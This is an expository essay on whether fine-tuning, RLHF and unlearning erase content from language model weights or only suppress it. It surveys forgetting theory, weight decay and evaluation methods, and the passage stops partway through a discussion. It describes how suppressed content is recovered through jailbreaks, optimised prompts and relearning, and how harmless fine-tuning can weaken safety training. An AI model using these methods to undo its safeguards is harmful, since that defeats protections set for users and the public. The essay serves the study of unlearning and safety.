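# Does fine-tuning or RLHF remove unwanted information from a language model, or only suppress it?

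## What would it mean to remove something from a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, store what it learned from its training data. Developers often find that a trained model produces content they do not want, such as a private address or instructions for breaking into a computer. They usually train the model further until it stops. That training may remove the content from the weights, or it may leave the content there and only suppress it in the model's output. The difference matters to a person who has asked a company to delete their data. It also matters to a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further and might recover suppressed content.

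### How a model gets its weights

Training starts from random weights and a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The network works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. A loss function scores the prediction: the lower the probability of the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. An algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent. In its simplest form the update is

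w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where w is one weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the current loss does not depend on a weight, its gradient is zero and the update leaves it alone.

This first and longest phase, pretraining, produces a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with a jumble of loosely related web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two tidy sentences. Both models had the fact, but they visibly differed in how they used it.

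Some developers add a mid-training stage on selected data before post-training, which in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning in general means further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, usually at a much lower learning rate. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) puts that rate at one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example conversations, so the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it.

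Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point, so the quantity to maximise is

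E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before RLHF. KL measures how much their output probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but needs no separate reward model, because it takes gradient steps directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Many recipes now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking it, for instance by testing whether a mathematical result is right.

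Post-training has usually used little compute compared with pretraining. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects post-training compute to keep growing.

### The case for expecting erasure

These mechanics suggest that training a model for long enough on something unrelated should erase all of its old content. Gradient descent changes the weights that the new task uses to suit that task. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, clears the weights that the new task leaves alone.

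The argument assumes that training on the new task changes the weights that carry the old content, but some of those weights may have a gradient close to zero. It also assumes that weight decay is turned on and has enough time to work, which may not be true either. The report on the open model family *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives a weight decay of 0.1 for continued pretraining, 0 for supervised fine-tuning, and either 0 or 0.01 for DPO.

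A rival intuition, which Lambert calls the elicitation interpretation, is that post-training draws out abilities the base model already had. If so, training against an unwanted ability might leave it in the model and only stop it from being drawn out. Lambert thinks this view will probably hold only for lighter post-training recipes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics can now get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to explain as a change of style.

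### Facts, skills and tendencies

A developer may want to remove a fact, a skill or a tendency from a model, and each calls for different evidence. A fact is a single item, such as a date. A skill, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, applies to new cases. A tendency is an inclination to behave in some way, such as flattering the user. A model can have a skill without the matching tendency. For example, a model that never insults anybody may still be able to write an insulting line for a character in a play. Training can therefore remove the tendency completely and leave the skill intact.

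It is hard to define exactly what a model should lose, even when removing a single fact. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that should forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop placing the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. Skills are even harder to define. In their example, a developer trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorisation. After an attempt to remove what it learned from them, the model might fail every problem in the collection but keep the general mathematical ability it gained from them.

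### Removal and suppression

Information is removed from a language model when the weights no longer contain it, so no method can recover it from them. If the model stops producing the information in normal use but its weights still contain it, the information is only suppressed.

Suppose a user asks two language models what year the World Health Organization (WHO) began. The first declines to answer. The second, whose training data never included the date, replies that it does not know. Neither reply gives the user the date, but a reworded question or a little further training on other trivia may draw it out of the first model. The second model can give the date only by a lucky guess or after someone supplies it.

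Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which is training designed to make a model lose specified data, knowledge or skills. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, separates those intended to remove information from those intended to suppress it. It describes suppression as the more pragmatic choice because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adds a middle level, at which training has weakened the knowledge inside the network without fully erasing it. A good definition of removal should therefore allow for degrees.

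### Standards for saying that something is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what would have happened if the fact had been different. Their example is the year the WHO was founded, 1948. They compare the actual model with one from a world where the WHO was founded in 1949, all the training data agree on that date, and the developer trains and unlearns in exactly the same way. If the final weights in the two worlds would differ predictably, they still contain the answer. If unlearning has removed it, the weights differ only because of randomness in training.

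Formally, let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, let θ be the weights after the initial training, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if and only if the mutual information between them is zero:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If a question has two equally likely answers, the uncertainty is one bit. If the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero, no method of studying the weights can do better than a coin toss. If some method recovers the right answer nine times in ten, the weights must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it. A successful recovery method therefore sets a minimum on how much information the weights contain, but a failed attempt proves little because a better method might work.

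The criterion also identifies retained information that ordinary scoring misses. Suppose training makes the model answer 1949 precisely because 1948 is right. Its accuracy on the question is zero, but its weights still depend on Y, because in the imagined world the same procedure would have produced a model that answers 1948. Anyone who knows the procedure can work out the right answer from the model's wrong one.

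Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the date won't change that. No one can compute the quantity directly for a large model, because that would require repeating the training in worlds with different answers, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from a relearning test.

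A different standard compares the treated model with a model trained from the start without the content. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for meeting this standard. Exact unlearning means that the treated model has the same probability distribution as a model trained on all the data except the forget set, the part whose influence should be removed. Approximate unlearning allows a stated distance between the two, measured in weights or behaviour.

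A lower score is therefore not always better. A control that was never trained on the forget set will still get some questions partly right, so a model that refuses them all scores lower than it should. A model can also meet one standard and fail the other. Scrambling every weight at random would bring the mutual information to zero, but the resulting model would not resemble the control. And if the WHO's founding year also appears in the retain set, the data whose influence should stay, the control will contain the year, and a treated model that matches the control may contain it too. That outcome suits a person who wants one document deleted, but not a developer who wants a dangerous fact removed.

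Training is random, so retraining a model without the unwanted data gives a different network each time. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore trained ten image classifiers without one class of pictures and used the whole group as their reference. An unlearning method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 98.98% on the others, almost exactly matching a retrained network. Its internal representations matched poorly. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, another retrained network scored 0.800 against the group, while the SCRUB network scored 0.517, lower than the original network's 0.580 before unlearning. A low score is not by itself evidence that the network retains the forgotten class, because a method that badly damaged the network scored 0.017. A high score does not prove removal either, and Yong and colleagues draw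 conclusions only from a mismatch.

Fully retraining a language model is usually too expensive. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, approximated it at realistic scale by repeating only the mid-training stage. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into a new mid-training run. The control was the institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

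Seeing a new document once raised its likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its held-out partner, or about 2% more probability per token. Held-out scientific papers, which neither model had seen, also gained 0.042 nats per token. This was more than the effect of exposure, apparently because the new run contained so many other scientific papers. Without the matched pairs, this familiarity with the genre would have looked like memory of specific documents.

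Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the full official post-training, and 89% of the average effect survived. Mid-training reduced the effect much more: documents inserted in its first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. These are faint statistical traces, far from text that somebody could read back. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the simplest comparison with the control identified only 3.8% of the seen ones.

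Jain and colleagues offer a standard that suits skills better, and it concerns activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes layer by layer on the way from input to output. They split an input x into a part that indicates the task and a part d that holds the data, for example an instruction to count a certain letter and the string to count it in. The model M possesses the capability f if, for every input of that kind, there is some layer l at which

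Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d)

where Readₗ is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at layer l. A model that prints the wrong count still possesses the ability to count if the right number is there to read halfway through. The definition applies within a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only 8-bit numbers, and Jain and colleagues call it idealised. A successful readout is good evidence against removal. An unsuccessful one is poor evidence for it, because a fact can sit in the weights without surfacing in the activations for a particular input.

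### Four kinds of test and how they mislead

The easiest way to test whether information has been removed is to ask for it in different ways. Testers reword the questions, translate them, turn them into multiple choice or add a jailbreak, which is a prompt built to get round a model's refusals. If the model still doesn't reveal the information, they may have missed a prompt that works. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs a model's activations on targeted topics. It withstood many automated attacks but later failed against handmade ones.

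A prompt can also supply the answer itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined prompts that a computer search optimises token by token. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits. About 1,430 bits can specify the answers to 55% of a test with 1,300 four-option questions, roughly the accuracy that such a string had achieved in earlier work. To test whether a prompt could supply answers in this way, the team overfitted a small Llama model to the answers of a biology test, optimised a prefix on it, and gave the prefix to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, but it may already have held some of the answers and expressed them badly, so it is unclear how much the prefix supplied. Accuracy also depends on how the test is marked. In another of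 their experiments, the optimised prefix gave 53.9% when the testers read off the most probable letter and 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations rather than its output, but it may compute the answer itself. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict the labels. The labels were invented for the experiment, so the model cannot have encoded them, and any success comes from the probe memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. The gap between the two scores is the probe's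 selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents as the answer to this problem. For a claim about removal, the more direct control is to run the same probe on a never-trained model, as Jain and colleagues did with small story-writing models.

Content may remain in a model even when a probe fails to find it. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus that a failed probe shows only that a linear classifier could not read the property at the chosen point. Deeb and Roger cite RMU as an example, because probes on RMU models perform poorly while jailbreaks still extract the information.

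Researchers can also change a network's internal parts and watch the output. They switch a component off (ablation) or replace its activations with those from another run (patching). *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews how these methods can mislead. The result depends on what replaces the original activations and on how the experimenter measures the output, and patching can alter behaviour by activating a dormant pathway that does not normally carry the feature. In a test of removal, activations copied from a model that still holds a fact could also introduce that fact. In the experiments of *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating every direction that a probe had used to read a variable did not remove the variable, and a newly fitted probe still recovered it.

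Relearning tests train a model briefly to see whether it regains lost content faster than a model that never had the content could learn it. Deeb and Roger note that without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a given number of training steps is few or many. The training may also teach the content afresh, and two checks for this gave different results. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) reports that its relearning text brought no gain when given to models that had never learned the target content. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100 to 500 questions from TOFU, a dataset about invented authors that was created after Phi-1.5 came out. The model's accuracy on held-out questions about other invented authors rose markedly. Both checks used Phi-1.5 and TOFU, but Feng and colleagues had rewritten the questions as multiple choice, and a model can probably learn from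 some of these questions what correct options tend to look like.

To test whether a model has lost a set of facts, Deeb and Roger train it on some of them and test it on others that can't be inferred from the first group. They checked this method with random birth years for invented people. After such training, a model that had never seen any of these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, where guessing among four options would give 25%. If an unlearned model scores far above that, the answers must have come from its weights.

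A low score is harder to interpret, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Training on some facts would then not bring back the rest, even though the weights still held them all. For skills, the test is difficult even to set up. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which cannot be split into independent parts because practicing some would help with the others.

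## Does training on an unrelated task overwrite the old one?

Neural networks often get much worse at an old task when they are trained on a new one. This effect, called catastrophic forgetting, is the main reason to expect further training to erase old content, though it may only suppress it. The mathematics of very simple models shows how this can happen, and also shows that training on an unrelated task is a poor way to erase anything.

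### Catastrophic forgetting

Psychologists noticed the problem in the late 1980s, when they were using small neural networks as models of human memory. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* describes an experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, and then trained it on new sums. The network forgot the first sums abruptly, whereas people who learn a second list of word pairs forget the first list fairly gradually. The title of Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) suggests that researchers questioned the effect from the start.

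Language models also get worse at old tasks when they are trained on new ones. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026) report results for T5-Large, a text model from Google, after fine-tuning on 15 tasks in turn, such as judging film reviews and answering yes-or-no questions. Afterwards, its average accuracy over all 15 was 7.4%, while a copy trained on all the tasks together reached 76.5%. Most of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so a model that had lost everything and guessed among them would score far higher than 7.4%. Erasure alone therefore doesn't explain the low score. The model had probably stopped giving the kind of answer each task called for, and it may also have lost some of what it had learned.

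### Why an unrelated task can leave old content alone

The simplest model that can forget is a linear one. Its output is the weighted sum w·x, where x is a list of input numbers and w is a list of weights of the same length. If the right answer is y and the loss is the squared error (y − w·x)², one step of gradient descent is

w ← w + 2η(y − w·x)x

The part in brackets is a single number, so the step is a multiple of x. Training on one example can therefore move the weights only along the direction of its input, and training on many examples can move them only in combinations of those directions. Without weight decay, any part of the weights at right angles (orthogonal) to all the new inputs stays unchanged, however long the training lasts.

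A linear model with two weights is enough for an example. Task 1 has the single input (1, 0), and task 2 has the single input (cos θ, sin θ), which is at an angle θ to the first. The correct outputs are 1 for task 1 and cos θ + sin θ for task 2, so the weights (1, 1) solve both. Training on task 2 starts from the weights (1, 0), the solution to task 1 that gradient descent reaches from zero.

For task 2 these weights give cos θ, which is too low by sin θ. Gradient descent moves them along (cos θ, sin θ) until that error is gone. The input has length 1, so the weights travel a distance of sin θ and end at

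(1 + sin θ cos θ, sin² θ)

For task 1 the new weights give 1 + sin θ cos θ instead of 1, so the squared error on task 1 is

(sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ)/4

The error is zero at 0°, where the tasks are the same, and rises to a peak of 0.25 at 45°. It falls back to zero at 90°, where the tasks are completely unrelated in the sense that their inputs are at right angles. Training on task 2 then causes no forgetting, because it changes only the second weight and task 1 uses only the first.

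The example also shows that a model can forget a task without the information being removed. Suppose the right answer to task 1 was some unknown number y, so that the weights were (y, 0) before task 2. Training on task 2 cannot change the part of the weights at right angles to the task 2 input, and the size of that part is y sin θ. Anyone who knows θ can therefore recover y exactly after training by measuring that part and dividing its size by sin θ. This works even at 45°, where the model does worst on task 1.

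In this model, the information disappears only at 0°, when task 2 has the same input as task 1 and its answer replaces y. Training on an unrelated input leaves the strongest trace of y. Training a chatbot to refuse a question it used to answer also pairs the same input with a new answer, but it may not erase the old one, because a deep network can change its answer by changing only some of the weights that produced the old answer.

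Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved the general result. They studied linear models with more weights than any one task can determine, and ran gradient descent on each task until the model fitted it perfectly. Each task's inputs span a set of directions, and the principal angles describe how two such sets lie relative to each other. Training on task 2 causes no forgetting of task 1, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°. For a single angle θ, forgetting is at most sin²(2θ)/8, which is the error in the worked example averaged over the two tasks. The proof assumes that some set of weights solves both tasks, so task 2 never contradicts task 1.

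A long series of related tasks can cause forgetting that a single unrelated task cannot. In the worked example, going straight from 0° to 90° leaves no error on task 1. Reaching 90° through nine tasks, each 10° further round than the last, leaves a squared error of 0.76, compared with 1 for weights of zero. Each task is close enough to the previous one to move the weights a little further from the old solution. Evron and colleagues proved that, with enough tasks arranged in a similar way, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to total. Even after the nine tasks, though, the weights still depend on the original answer, at about 15% of its original strength.

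### How similarity and spare capacity matter

Image networks also forget an old task most when the new one is moderately similar to it. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained a network to tell apart two kinds of animal or two kinds of object, with a third category for other images. They then trained it on a blend of this task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task, and varied the proportions. The network forgot the original task most when the proportions were intermediate.

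To explain this, Ramasesh and colleagues treated the network's last layer as a linear model whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. The worked example then applies to features instead of raw inputs. If the features of the old and new images don't overlap, training the last layer on the new images doesn't change its output on the old ones.

Images that look unrelated to a person may still share features in a network. A network trained only to tell two objects apart forgot more of that task when it was then trained on animals than when it was trained on other objects. But a network first trained on two animals and two objects together forgot the objects more than the animals when it was then trained on new objects. Ramasesh and colleagues think the first network didn't have to represent animals and objects differently to do its task, while the second had learned to distinguish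 them. A developer therefore can't tell from the topic of a fine-tuning dataset whether training on it will affect what the model learned about another topic.

Forgetting was also concentrated in the layers nearest the output. When Ramasesh and colleagues reset those layers to their values from before task 2, accuracy on task 1 rose significantly. Resetting the lower layers helped less, apparently because they had kept much of what task 1 needed. Similarity between tasks may matter less in other kinds of learning. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis on small navigation problems, Graham (2023) found no significant effect of similarity on its own.

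Another reason large models forget little is that two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their typical overlap in p dimensions is about 1/√p, where 1 means the same direction, so in a billion dimensions it is about 0.00003. Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, studied a linear model in which task 2 is a random rotation of task 1. They proved that the added error on task 1 shrinks at least as fast as √(n/p), where n is the number of training examples and p the number of weights. The bound is loose because its constant is 66, so it guarantees a better score than an untrained model's only when there are more than about 4,000 weights per example. In their simulations, forgetting was already shrinking with far fewer weights per example.

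If there is little spare capacity, the most dissimilar tasks cause the most forgetting. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, made task 2 by rotating task 1's inputs at random in some of the dimensions and leaving the rest alone. Let α be the share of dimensions rotated and d the number of independent directions that a task's inputs span. When d is tiny compared with p, the expected forgetting for the worst possible data is

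α²(1 − α)²

Forgetting peaks at α = 0.5, where half the dimensions rotate, and falls back to zero at α = 1. When d equals p, forgetting is 2α, so it rises to 2 at α = 1, twice the error of a model whose weights are all zero. Task 2's inputs then span every direction, so no part of the old weights is at right angles to them, and the new solution replaces the old one completely. The unrelated task does erase the old one in this case, but only because the new data covers every direction. At α = 1, forgetting falls to 0.875 when d is half of p and to about 0.01 when d is 1% of p.

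These results are compatible with those of Evron and colleagues, who found no forgetting between the most different tasks, because the two teams mean different things by "most different". Evron and colleagues mean tasks at right angles, while Goldfarb and colleagues mean tasks related by a completely random rotation. The angle that a random rotation produces depends on the number of weights. With two weights and one input per task, the average angle is 45°, the worst case in the worked example. As the number of weights grows, the average approaches 90° and the forgetting goes away.

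Goldfarb and colleagues saw some of this in small neural networks that read handwritten digits. The second task used the same pictures with the pixels shuffled inside a central square. In a network 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in a picture 28 pixels across. In a network 20 units wide, shuffling the whole picture caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it. Fine-tuning datasets are usually small compared with what large language models could fit, so the wide network is probably the better guide to fine-tuning them.

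### Orthogonal updates as protection

Some continual-learning researchers deliberately make weight updates orthogonal to the directions they want to preserve, so that a model can learn new tasks without losing old ones. Nayak and colleagues call their method orthogonal subspace fine-tuning. Before each new task, they break every weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix acts along them. They freeze the strongest directions, on the assumption that these carry the existing knowledge, and train only the rest. They freeze a larger share in layers that seem more important, with a minimum of 10% and a target of 80% for important layers. During training, they also remove any part of a gradient that would turn the trainable directions towards the frozen ones.

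With this method, T5-Large averaged 71.3% on the 15 tasks, compared with 7.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and close to the 76.5% from training on all the tasks together. The same kind of model can therefore forget almost everything or very little, depending on the directions in which training is allowed to change its weights.

The protection was incomplete. In another test, Nayak and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on eight tasks in turn. Its score on a broad test of knowledge rose slightly, from 46.6 to 47.7, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 26.1 to 7.7. Accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 8.3 points under ordinary fine-tuning. The final average was still much higher, at 48.4% against 23.0%, so most of the gain in this test seems to have come from learning each task better initially. The strongest directions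 in a weight matrix only approximate the ones that old skills depend on, which may be why some skills were lost.

The method is meant to preserve old knowledge by keeping updates at right angles to it. If this works, a developer who fine-tunes on an unrelated task to erase old knowledge may accidentally preserve it, because those updates may also be at right angles to that knowledge.

### Where the linear picture stops

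The linear analysis does not hold for real networks, because tasks share weights even when their inputs have nothing in common, and the gradients change during training.

A network with three weights shows how training on one task can change the output for an unrelated one. Its output is a(w·x), where the single weight a starts at 1 and w starts at (1, 0). Task 1 has input (1, 0) and answer 1, which the network gets right. Task 2 has input (0, 1) and answer 1. The first step of training on task 2 changes only the second number in w, which task 1 does not use. Once that number is above zero, training also raises a, which increases the output for task 1 too. If training continues in small steps until the network fits task 2, a and the output for task 1 both end at about 1.27. A linear approximation around the starting weights predicts that the output for task 1 would stay at 1. The first number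 in w is still 1, so the old answer is still in the weights even though the network no longer gives it.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the same effect to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

Here g is the gradient of the new task at the start, and H describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. If the first term is at right angles to the directions that safety depends on but the second is not, movement along those directions grows with t² and the damage with t⁴, so doubling a short training run multiplies the damage by sixteen. The proof applies only close to the starting point, and only if H moves the weights in those directions.

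Springer and colleagues tested the idea on small Qwen and Llama models, but computing the second term took too much computation, so they measured how much the finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap separated harmful datasets from harmless ones in most cases. The separation was not clear with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices in place of the full weights. The tests support a link between overlap and damage, but they don't show that changing gradients caused the overlap. Damage in this theory means a lower probability for the safe answers, so the weights could still hold what safety training put there.

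Features shared between tasks can also cause forgetting. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes a theoretical result that a network forgets when a feature from task 1 appears strongly in task 2 but is irrelevant to the correct answers there. Language tasks share a lot, from grammar to the meanings of common words, so two tasks are unlikely to be exactly orthogonal in a language model.

How far a network departs from the linear theory depends on how much its features change during training. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier theory, including that of Evron and colleagues and of Goldfarb and Hand, assumes fixed features. They trained image networks with a setting that controls how much the features change. Forgetting stayed low when the features barely changed and rose sharply when they changed more. Making a network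 wider reduced forgetting only when it also kept the features nearly fixed.

In one set of experiments, Graldi and colleagues included many kinds of pictures in each task. The features a network learned on the first task also worked for later tasks, so they changed little and the network forgot less. They call this the pretraining effect. A large language model may benefit from it even more, because its pretraining covers so much text that a fine-tuning task rarely needs new features. Graldi and colleagues tested only small image networks, though.

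## Does weight decay erase what the new task does not use?

Without weight decay, a linear model keeps any part of its old weights that is at right angles to the new task's inputs. Weight decay shrinks old content even where the new task provides no gradient, but at normal fine-tuning settings it does so far too slowly to erase that content.

### How fast an unused weight shrinks

Developers usually train language models with AdamW. This is a version of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's average recent gradient by the gradient's typical size. A weight with a steady gradient therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small. AdamW also shrinks the weight, as a separate operation. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, give the update for one weight as

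wₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, λ is the weight decay, m̂ₜ and v̂ₜ are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Now take a weight that gets no gradient. Many models have a separate list of input numbers for each token, for example, and the numbers for a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data get none. The last term is then zero, and each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηₜλ. After T steps it is

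w_T = w₀ (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ w₀ exp(−λ Σ ηₜ)

The approximation holds because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small. Only the sum of the learning rates matters, so a schedule that falls steadily to zero shrinks the weight about half as much as a constant rate equal to its peak. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formula to estimate how much of a model's random starting weights is left after training.

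At a constant learning rate, the weight falls to 37% of its starting value in 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the timescale of the decay. Halving the weight takes about 0.7 timescales, and shrinking it to 1% takes 4.6. Wang and Aitchison show that the weights that do get gradients are a moving average of past updates, covering roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps.

| Setting | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Timescale in steps | Shrinkage after 1,000 steps |
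|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 33,000 | 3% |
| Fine-tuning | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning with weaker decay | 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 2,000,000 | 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning without decay | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | none | 0% |

After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning with a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight still has 99.9% of its original value. Shrinking it to 1% of that value would take 4.6 million steps.

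These settings are realistic, and if anything they favour erasure. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, describe 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining. For fine-tuning, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) puts the usual value at around 0.05 and reports that changing it had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss. Some recipes use no decay, including the supervised fine-tuning of Apertus 1.5 and the recipe in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). The latter covers learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and at the top of that range a decay of 0.1 would have a timescale of only 1,000 steps. The fine-tuning rate of 10⁻⁵ in the table is 30 times lower than the pretraining rate, which is within the range that Jain and colleagues give.

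The effect of a decay value depends on the formula. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW with a formula that multiplies the weight by 1 − λ and leaves out the base learning rate. In that version, a value of 0.1 would remove a tenth of the weight at every step. Common libraries such as PyTorch use the product ηλ instead, as in the formula above.

Rounding can stop the shrinkage. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language-model training, keeps only two or three significant digits. If a developer stores the weights only in this format, multiplying a weight by 0.999999 leaves it unchanged. Many training programs avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

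Shrinking a weight, even by a large factor, would not remove information by itself. Anyone who knew that a weight had shrunk to 1% of its old value could recover that value by multiplying by 100. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, information is removed only if the final weights no longer depend on the old answer. That would require something else, such as noise from later updates, to make what is left undetectable.

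### What decay does over a whole pretraining run

Pretraining has a higher learning rate than fine-tuning and can last for more than a million steps, so weight decay has a larger effect. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) calculated how much of each early update remains in the final weights of some large models. For OLMo-7B, an open model, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to nearly nothing by the end. For Llama 3 405B, the updates from the first 10% had done so, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

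They also measured forgetting directly by training a model with 124 million parameters and mixing benchmark questions into one stretch of its training data, repeating some of them 144 times. Just after that stretch, the model was much better at predicting these questions than similar ones it had never seen. After another 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, its accuracy on the two sets was the same. Showing OLMo-7B each question four times raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of the gain.

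Bordt and colleagues repeated the small-model experiment with four decay values, and stronger decay made the model forget sooner. The plot for the strongest decay covers 120 steps, compared with 62,500 for a decay of 0.1. In every case the model forgot faster than the shrinkage formula predicts, and it also forgot with no decay, so the new data must have caused much of the forgetting. When the team trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, some of the advantage on the old questions never went away.

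These results are the best evidence that decay helps to erase content from language models, but they have two limits. Bordt and colleagues measured accuracy and loss on the questions but did not try to retrain the model on them, so some trace may have remained in the weights. Decay also can't erase content that later training keeps reinforcing, even if the early updates that taught it have decayed away. The first tenth of Llama 3 405B's training presumably taught it most of English grammar, which it still has because later text kept reinforcing it.

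Stronger weight decay in pretraining also makes a model easier to change afterwards. Han and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay values, then fine-tuned them on reasoning and other tasks. The models pretrained with values of 0.3 to 1.0, above the usual 0.1, performed best after fine-tuning. Linear probes also read the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from the models with stronger decay, according to the team's own summary, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026).

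### Noise and decay in a long fine-tuning run

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what weight decay does when fine-tuning lasts far longer than usual. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language. Its grammar expands each symbol into smaller ones until only visible tokens are left, and each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. In the main experiment, each symbol had six expansions, and the team fine-tuned the network for up to 10 million steps on text that used only three of them.

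The network soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, but its internal activations still represented them as equivalent to the kept ones, and this changed only after orders of magnitude more steps. Luo and colleagues tested for this equivalence by fitting a linear probe to identify symbols in text with only kept expansions, then applying it to text in which the symbol of interest had a deleted expansion. A high score meant that the network still represented the deleted expansion in the same way as the kept ones.

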